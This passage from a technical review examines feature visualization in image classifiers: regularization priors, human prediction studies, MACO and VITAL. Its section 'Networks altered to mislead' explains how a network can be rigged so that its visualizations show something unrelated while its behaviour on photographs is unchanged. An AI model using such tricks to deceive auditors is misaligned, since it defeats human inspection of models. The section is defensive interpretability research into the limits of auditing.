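| Loss of response after removing the coarse wave | 10% | 88% |
| Loss of response after removing the fine wave | 90% | 12% |
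| Correlation of predicted and actual responses, photographs | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The same, for images in which both waves vary equally | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The smooth image would pass a test based on removal alone, because the coarse wave causes most of the response to that image. The activation, however, shows that something is missing. Prediction works well for photographs and badly for images with more fine detail. With a fine weight of 30, the correlation for photographs falls from 0.94 to 0.31.

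The L2 image scores higher only because the calculation assumes a viewer who can compare fine waves exactly. In a real network, the equivalent image looks like static, and most people could predict little from it. The prediction measure should therefore account for readability, but a program can compute the activation and the effect of removal without anyone understanding the image.

### Network or prior?

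A visible trait in a reconstructed image can come from the network or from the prior. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from the deepest layers of VGG-VD-16, some results had large green regions. They argued that the green probably came from the network, because their prior only encourages smoothness and treats all colour channels equally.

The argument is sound for hue, because a prior that penalizes an image and its recoloured version equally can't explain why optimization produced one rather than the other. But the argument doesn't cover the size of the regions, since the prior does favour large areas of one colour. A smoothness penalty is zero inside a uniform area, so even a slight preference for green in the network could turn much of the picture green once the penalty has suppressed the competing fine patterns. The large green region may therefore come from the network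 and the prior together, rather than from either alone.

Changing the network while keeping the prior fixed gives more direct evidence. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs whose colour channels they had rearranged from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. The visualizations had the rearranged colours too. The image generator they used as a prior had not changed, so the colours must have come from the classifier. In a similar test, the green regions should turn blue if their colour comes from the classifier. If they stayed green, something in the visualization procedure would be responsible.

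In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared a standard classifier with one trained adversarially. Adversarial training makes the small change to each photograph that most harms the network's prediction, then trains the network on the changed photograph. For each network, they generated images that maximized single values in the second-to-last layer, with no regularization. The standard network mostly gave meaningless patterns, while the adversarially trained one gave recognizable features. These features stayed the same from different starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that excited the same units most.

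The same procedure produced clearer images from adversarially trained networks than from standard ones, so the difference must come from the networks. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns, which moves the prior from the visualization to the training. This avoids the problem of telling whether a feature in the image comes from the unit or from the visualization's prior, but only for networks trained this way. These networks respond to different features than standard networks do and are somewhat less accurate, so their clear images don't show what the units in an existing standard network respond to. When the same researchers visualized a standard VGG16 with jitter and rotation, the images looked better but still showed no recognizable features. A stronger prior could have made the images more attractive without making the units easier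 to understand.

A map of the gradients can narrow down where the unit affected the image. *VITAL* (2025), a visualization method, averages the gradients over the whole run and makes areas with small values transparent, because those areas stay close to the starting noise. A smoothness penalty may still have shaped what appears in the areas that remain visible.

### Offert's objection

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objects that regularization is already a form of interpretation. He argues that a network's internal states have no equivalent in human concepts. Unregularized images of them mean nothing to us, so researchers add natural-image priors and express the states in terms of photographs. This "pre-interpretation" limits the kinds of things the picture can show before a viewer begins to interpret it.

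Offert's example is a classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornography. Gabriel Goh synthesized the images that it rates as least pornographic and got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Landscapes aren't an obvious opposite of pornography, and Goh suggested that the training data had contained such scenes as negative examples. Offert takes this as a case of human bias built into a model. But Goh used a learned image generator, which produces natural-looking scenes regardless of what the classifier responds to. Without a control such as the rearranged colours, it is unclear how much of the scenery comes from the classifier's bias and how much from the generator's. The example therefore arguably illustrates Offert's point about regularization better than it illustrates human bias in the classifier.

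An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems takes the objection further. Researchers adjust the procedure until people can make sense of the images, so readable images are the expected result and can't confirm that the units themselves are intelligible. The essay compares this to an experimenter who tries many statistical analyses and reports the significant one. Such exploration is legitimate for generating hypotheses, but testing them requires a procedure fixed in advance.

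Both objections are convincing as limits on what a readable picture can prove, but they don't imply that such pictures are arbitrary. The rearranged colours and the adversarially trained network show that the same procedure can give different results on different networks. A researcher can also tune the settings on one group of units, then apply them unchanged to others and report every result. If the images for the second group predict how those units respond to new photographs, the tuning can't explain that success.

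Offert recommends showing many images of an internal state rather than a single one. This helps with units like the one that responds to both cats and cars, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the images share. For example, twenty images made with the same heavy blur will all lack fine texture.

### Varying the prior strength

A series of images with different prior strengths addresses this problem more directly. *VITAL* includes such a comparison for the weights of its total variation and L2 penalties. For the two-pattern unit with a fine weight of 3, combine an L2 penalty of weight 1 with a smoothness penalty of weight λ:

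c + 3f − (c² + f²) − λ((π/8)²c² + π²f²)

| λ | Coarse wave relative to fine wave | Response at equal contrast, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 59% |
| 10 | 13 | 39% |

Someone who sees only the image at λ = 10 would miss the fine wave. Across the series, the wave fades as λ increases. As with a series of blur widths, the drop in the unit's response shows that the wave contributed to it. A trait that is already clear at a low λ can't be a product of heavy smoothing.

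The order in which patterns fade is less informative. A smoothness penalty weakens the fine wave relative to the coarse one whatever the unit's weights, so a shape that persists to the end of the series isn't necessarily the most important one. A falling response also doesn't show whether a fine pattern is one the unit uses in photographs or a blind spot that photographs never trigger. Telling these apart requires the tests on filtered photographs or on a second network.

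Images at the weak end of the series are also hard to inspect. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed their prior, random fine patterns dominated the image and little was recognizable, so they couldn't just look for the green regions in an unregularized image. Blurring a copy of the finished image for display can help, because this blur doesn't affect the optimization. Any broad green area that remains visible therefore formed without a smoothness penalty. If no such area appears, green may still raise the activation, but too weakly to compete with the fine patterns.

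Changing one weight also tests only one assumption. If every image in the series uses the same starting image, bias towards the centre and number of steps, those choices may still be why each one shows a single object in the middle.

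## Tests of what regularized images reveal about a unit

The calculations for the two-pattern unit assume a viewer who can compare patterns exactly. Since 2020, researchers have shown real viewers regularized images and asked them to predict how a unit responds to photographs. Others have altered networks to produce misleading images, compared activations layer by layer, or worked out mathematically what a maximum can reveal about a function. Nearly all of these tests use the 2017 recipe from *Feature Visualization* or a close copy, so they evaluate one combination of regularizers as a whole.

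### Predicting responses to photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the responses of channels inside GoogLeNet. They made the synthetic images with Lucid and the 2017 settings, and added a term that rewards differences between images for the same channel.

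In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one with a very high activation for the channel and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Except in a control condition, nine reference images with high activations and nine with low activations appeared beside the photographs. These were synthetic images or other photographs, depending on the condition.

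The first experiment had ten participants who knew convolutional networks, and it covered 45 channels, 36 of them chosen at random. Participants were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to chance. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

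A second experiment with 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, covered 80 channels. The gap was larger than in the first, with scores of 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With only one high-activation image as reference, the scores fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople. In the first experiment, channels picked for their readable images gave slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. So the images that researchers choose to publish may look better than average without being much more informative.

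The task measures how well participants predict the unit's response, and prediction is easier because the two photographs come from opposite ends of the channel's range. The task also doesn't distinguish a feature that causes the response from one that usually accompanies it. The unit in the earlier example responds to birds and ignores branches, but the two have a correlation of 0.8 in photographs. If one photograph is 2.5 standard deviations above the average in bird strength and the other is 2.5 below, their branch strengths differ by 4 standard deviations on average, give or take 0.85. A participant who believes the unit detects branches would therefore pick the right photograph almost every time.

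Reference photographs contain all these accompanying features, which may explain part of their advantage. Borowski and colleagues considered a related concern, that the comparison might be unfair to synthetic images because the references and test images were both strongly activating photographs. They defended the comparison by arguing that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images.

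### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

*Feature Visualization* recommends synthetic images because they should separate causes from correlations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image's area. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

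The experiment used 18 GoogLeNet channels and five kinds of reference images, with 50 online participants for each kind. Besides synthetic images, photographs and no references at all, it included a mixture of both types and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Together with an online repetition of the earlier task, which had 260 participants, the results are:

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
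|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, laboratory, 10 people | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same, 23 people | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| The same, online, 260 people | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Choose between two occlusions, online | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic images improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points over no references, and the mixture and the blurred photographs helped about as much. People can score 60% without references because the network often responds to whatever is most prominent. A rule that picks the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63%, as did a rule that picks the copy whose square hides the less varied area. The two first authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

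This task applies the removal measure to photographs and tests whether a person can use the synthetic image to predict the result. Photographs no longer had an advantage, which fits the idea that accompanying features helped them in the first task. But the occlusion task is also harder, which could hide a real difference. A square of fixed size often covers several features or only part of one, so even someone who knew exactly what the channel detects might not always know which copy activates it more.

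The squares might also have changed the activation by adding edges to the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the network's five most likely classes before and after occlusion overlapped in 97.8% of cases. This rules out a drastic change in the network's overall output, but the edges could still have affected a single channel.

### Newer networks and harder choices

Researchers tuned many regularizers on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on nine networks with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images. They drew 84 random units from each network and had 30 people judge each one, which gave 76,000 valid responses.

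They found that the usual settings did not carry over to other networks. The best number of steps and the best weight for the diversity term sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. For each unit, they therefore ran at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient no longer shrank. They then searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still excited the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. They kept the rest of the method the same.

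This approach gave incoherent pictures for two of the networks, both vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and don't rely on convolutions. A published alternative produced readable pictures by adding large-scale noise during optimization, but the study treated this as a random search for images that excite the unit. Without the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again. The synthetic condition therefore covers only the seven convolutional networks.

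For all seven networks, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, people were significantly more accurate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard version, and more accurate than for every other network except GoogLeNet. This agrees with the clearer images that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks, and shows that the clarity helps with prediction, although photographs still helped far more for this network.

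The study then made the choice harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on image–caption pairs. Participants compared photographs near the 99th percentile of the unit's activation with ones near the corresponding low end, instead of the most extreme photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile is still a strong example, since only about 12,800 in a set of 1.28 million excite the unit more. Yet accuracy dropped almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with photographs.

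So an image can excite a unit more than any photograph and still be nearly useless for predicting the unit's response to fairly strong examples. The activation and prediction measures give conflicting results in real networks, as they did for the two-pattern unit.

The activation measure is more demanding for biological neurons, because an experimenter can't compute a living neuron's gradient and has to optimize the image on a model of the neuron before showing it to the animal. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) lists several such uses in neuroscience, including 2019 work by Walker and colleagues on "inception loops" and by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo on controlling neural populations with synthesized images. This setting could also isolate what a regularizer contributes. If smoothing an image lowers the model's response but raises the real neuron's, it has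 removed patterns that only the model responds to.

### What the human studies leave open about regularization

None of the three human studies varied the strength of the prior, so they show how much people learn from images made with the 2017 recipe, but not whether a weaker or stronger prior would help more. The success of photographs isn't clear evidence for strong priors. Although photographs sit at the strong end of the 2017 ordering, they also differ from synthetic images in other ways. They show familiar scenes, usually with a single object, and haven't been optimized to exaggerate anything.

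GoogLeNet's good results are similarly ambiguous. Its units may be easier to understand, or the recipe may suit GoogLeNet best because researchers developed it on that network. The 2023 study reduced this bias by tuning the number of steps and the diversity weight, but it did not change the ranges of shifts, rotations and scales or the constraint on high frequencies.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's 13 participants compared regularization strengths, but they judged which image was easier to understand rather than predicting anything. The two designs would be easy to combine. The 2023 study needed 63 participants, at 40 trials each, to collect 30 responses for each of 84 units. Testing five regularization strengths would therefore take 315 participants. At that study's rate of $2.79 each, paying them would cost about $880 before fees and rejected responses. If the best strength differed between early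 and late layers, as it did for feature inversion, a single strength would be the wrong choice for the whole network.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone could change a network's visualizations while leaving its behaviour on photographs intact. They built a small circuit around a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, one can write the circuit as

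B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose D = 3, F = 5 and k = 100. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 5, so the new unit A behaves exactly like the feather unit. For a synthetic image, B is 3 and C is 0, so the gradient of A passes only through the doughnut unit and activation maximization produces an image of a doughnut.

The classifier has to recognize a synthetic image at every stage of the optimization. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs and 472,500 images taken from different points in optimization runs, and it reached 99.49% accuracy on images it had not seen. They added the circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, so that visualizing one class produced another class's visualization. In another version, visualizing the units produced an arbitrary picture such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1%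 to 68.7%.

A second method, which needs no classifier, uses the fact that optimized images usually excite a unit far more than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues gave each channel in a ResNet-50 layer an additional filter that stays at zero for all photographs and switches on only at higher activations. Once on, it dominates the gradient. All 512 channels in the layer then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

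Switching off the usual regularizers (jitter, rescaling and rotation) changed the first method's visualizations substantially, but the classifier recognized them just as reliably. The weakness therefore doesn't come from transformation robustness, and removing that robustness doesn't fix it. Starting the second method from a photograph instead of noise made no difference either.

A prior that kept the activation within the range produced by photographs would prevent the added filter from switching on, but an attacker could lower the threshold. Geirhos and colleagues had to do this for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because some photographs excited its units more than the optimized images did. They used the 99th percentile of activations to set the threshold, and accuracy fell only from 63.92% to 63.78%.

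These experiments require someone who can alter the network and knows how others will inspect it. They are a good reason not to rely on feature visualization when auditing a network from an untrusted developer, but they don't show that training produces such circuits by itself. Geirhos and colleagues also describe two attacks from 2024. Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned a network to manipulate its visualizations, and Nanfack and colleagues changed which photographs excite a unit most without changing its visualizations. An attacker can target either the synthetic images or the photographs, so comparing them is not a complete defence.

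### Processing paths in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes visualizations and photographs of the same class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each class unit, and recorded the activations in every layer. For each pair of images, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations in each layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

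The visualizations' similarity scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, an image made for a cat class was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by synthetic images looking unusual. They calculated the same scale with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. Unusual appearance could therefore explain the result only if the visualizations were far more unusual than these photographs.

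Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The experiment shows that optimized images can reach a high class score through different intermediate activations, even in a network that nobody has tampered with. But it covers only class units in one network, and the correlation also depends on where things are in the image. In the first layer, for example, the correlation is computed over 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position.

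A feature's position can greatly affect the measured similarity between two images. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations are (1, 0, 0, 0) for one image and (0, 0, 1, 0) for another. Both images contain the same feature at the same strength, but their rank correlation is −1/3. Part of the low similarity could reflect layout, since optimized images often scatter fragments over the canvas while most ImageNet photographs have one central object. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the low similarity is due to layout.

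The experiment also used a single set of regularizers. A stronger prior might raise the similarity without making the image more faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass their test, although the unit doesn't respond to the cow. The test is therefore better at detecting a prior that is too weak than one that adds too much to the image.

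### What the maximum leaves undetermined

The theoretical part of the study is about an ideal visualization, which shows a viewer exactly which image gives a unit its highest response, which gives its lowest, and what both responses are. The question is how well the viewer can then predict the unit's response to any other image.

Suppose the inputs form a line from 0 to 1, and the unit has its lowest response, 0, at one end and its highest, 1, at the other. One possible unit stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises steadily to 1. Another rises steadily to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. Both fit everything the viewer knows, but at the midpoint their responses are 0 and 1, so any prediction there is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Someone who hasn't seen the visualization can always predict 0.5 and never be off by more than that.

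Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general, and even for units known to increase steadily with their inputs. No method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a better prediction. In many cases, a viewer can't be sure whether the unit's response to a new image will be closer to its highest or its lowest response.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with participants scoring well above chance. The theorem doesn't cover which networks training tends to produce, and training may favour units whose behaviour is easy to guess from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 84 GoogLeNet units from the 2023 human study. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimization tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and the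 human score. A second measure, based on how far the whole optimization path deviates from a straight line, showed no relation to the human score. They describe the finding as preliminary.

For a linear unit with bounded inputs, the maximum alone doesn't identify the weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention regularization only once in their theory, where they note that adding a regularizer could fix this. For the two-pixel unit, capping the pixel values alone gives the image (1, 1) whether the weights are (3, 4) or (1, 100), while an L2 penalty gives an image whose pixel values have the same ratio as the weights. From that image, a viewer can predict the ratio of any two of the unit's responses and, if the penalty strength λ is known, the responses themselves.

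In this case, the regularizer makes the image more informative as well as easier to read. The calculation depends on the unit being linear and on choosing the right regularizer, since the α = 6 penalty would make the two pixels almost equal. For a unit with several separate peaks, a single image at one peak cannot show what happens at the others, whatever the penalty.

### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

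More recent methods replace some of the hand-designed constraints with statistics taken from real images. Fel and colleagues introduced one called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Besides its strength, or magnitude, each Fourier wave in an image has a phase, which determines where its light and dark parts fall. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed at values typical of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

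φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns both back into an image.

Fixing an image's Fourier magnitudes makes several older regularizers redundant. The L2 penalty, the penalty equivalent to blurring and the β = 2 smoothness term are all weighted sums of the squared magnitudes, if one ignores the image's borders. These penalties are therefore constant when the magnitudes are fixed, so their weights don't need tuning.

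Fixing the magnitudes of an image's waves prevents an excess of fine noise, but the arrangement of edges and objects still has to come from the network. An image whose waves all have random phases satisfies the constraint perfectly and looks like a patch of clouds, so *Sparks of Explainability* overstates the constraint's effect when it describes it as keeping the image within the space of natural images.

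Fixed magnitudes also limit what the image can reveal about the unit. Take the two-pattern unit again, with a weight of 1 for the coarse wave. In photographs the variances of the coarse and fine waves are 64 and 1, so their typical strengths are 8 and 1. The table gives the strength of the coarse wave relative to the fine one in each optimized image:

| Weight of the fine wave | L2 penalty | Smoothness penalty | Fixed magnitudes |
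|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 21 | 8 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 0 | No fine wave | No fine wave | 8 |

With fixed magnitudes, the ratio is the same for every unit. Even if the unit ignores the fine wave, the wave appears at its usual strength, with an arbitrary phase. If the fine weight is 30, the image reaches 16% of the highest possible response at equal contrast, compared with 45% for the smoothness penalty. A viewer can learn from the phases which arrangement the unit prefers, but not how much the unit depends on fine detail. MACO can highlight the areas that matter most to the unit, which helps a viewer exclude irrelevant regions but not irrelevant frequencies within a region.

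*Sparks of Explainability* reports that MACO significantly outperforms the 2017 Fourier method, both visually and in quantitative tests, and that it works on large modern networks without a learned image generator. In the 2023 paper's human study, people found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16 across the study's conditions. So a method can produce presentable images for newer architectures even though their units remain harder to understand.

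A quantitative comparison would be unfair if it scored images on how closely their spectra match those of photographs, because that would favour MACO by construction. The cloud-like image with random phases would also get a perfect score, even though it contains no information about the unit.

### Matching distributions of features

*VITAL* (2025) replaces fixed magnitudes with a constraint that the network's activations have the same distribution for the synthetic image as for real images. Earlier methods of this kind matched only averages and variances, which *VITAL* describes as too simple for real images. It instead uses sort matching, which compares the two sets of activations in order of size.

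Suppose a channel has the activations 0.2, 3, 1 and 0 at four positions in the synthetic image, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 in a real one. Sorting the synthetic activations gives 0, 0.2, 1 and 3, and the real ones are already in order. Matching the two sorted lists by rank gives the four positions in the synthetic image targets of 1, 2, 1 and 0. The second position still has the highest activation, but its target is 2, the highest value in the real image, instead of 3.

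The constraint determines how often each activation level occurs in a channel, but not where it occurs. In one layer, it therefore has the same limitation as a penalty on pixel values, which is the same for a photograph and a shuffled copy of its pixels. Matching several layers reduces this problem because activations in later layers depend on how the features in earlier layers are arranged. Some of the resulting images resemble paintings, so the prior adds a recognizable style.

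*VITAL* reports that the visualized network assigns the paper's images to the intended class more often than it does MACO's. The images also score much higher than those of every other method compared when they are evaluated with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. In two user studies, people found *VITAL*'s images easier to match with given labels or pictures. The paper acknowledges that the field has no agreed benchmarks or clearly defined metrics.

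The visualized network's accuracy on the images is close to what the optimization maximizes, so it counts as a measure of activation and can't establish that an image is readable, as the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues show. CLIP is a better test of readability because the optimizer doesn't use its gradients, and human judgment is better still. But both tests measure how recognizable an image is, and a prior based on real images can make a class recognizable even if the unit contributes nothing. If the real images come from the class being visualized, matching their features may introduce much of what identifies it.

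One way to measure the prior's contribution is to run the method with the same real images but without maximizing the unit's response. If CLIP and human viewers still identified the class about as often, the high scores would come mostly from the prior. If recognition fell sharply, the difference would come from the unit. The same control would work for MACO and for the 2017 recipe, where the regularizers alone should produce nothing recognizable.
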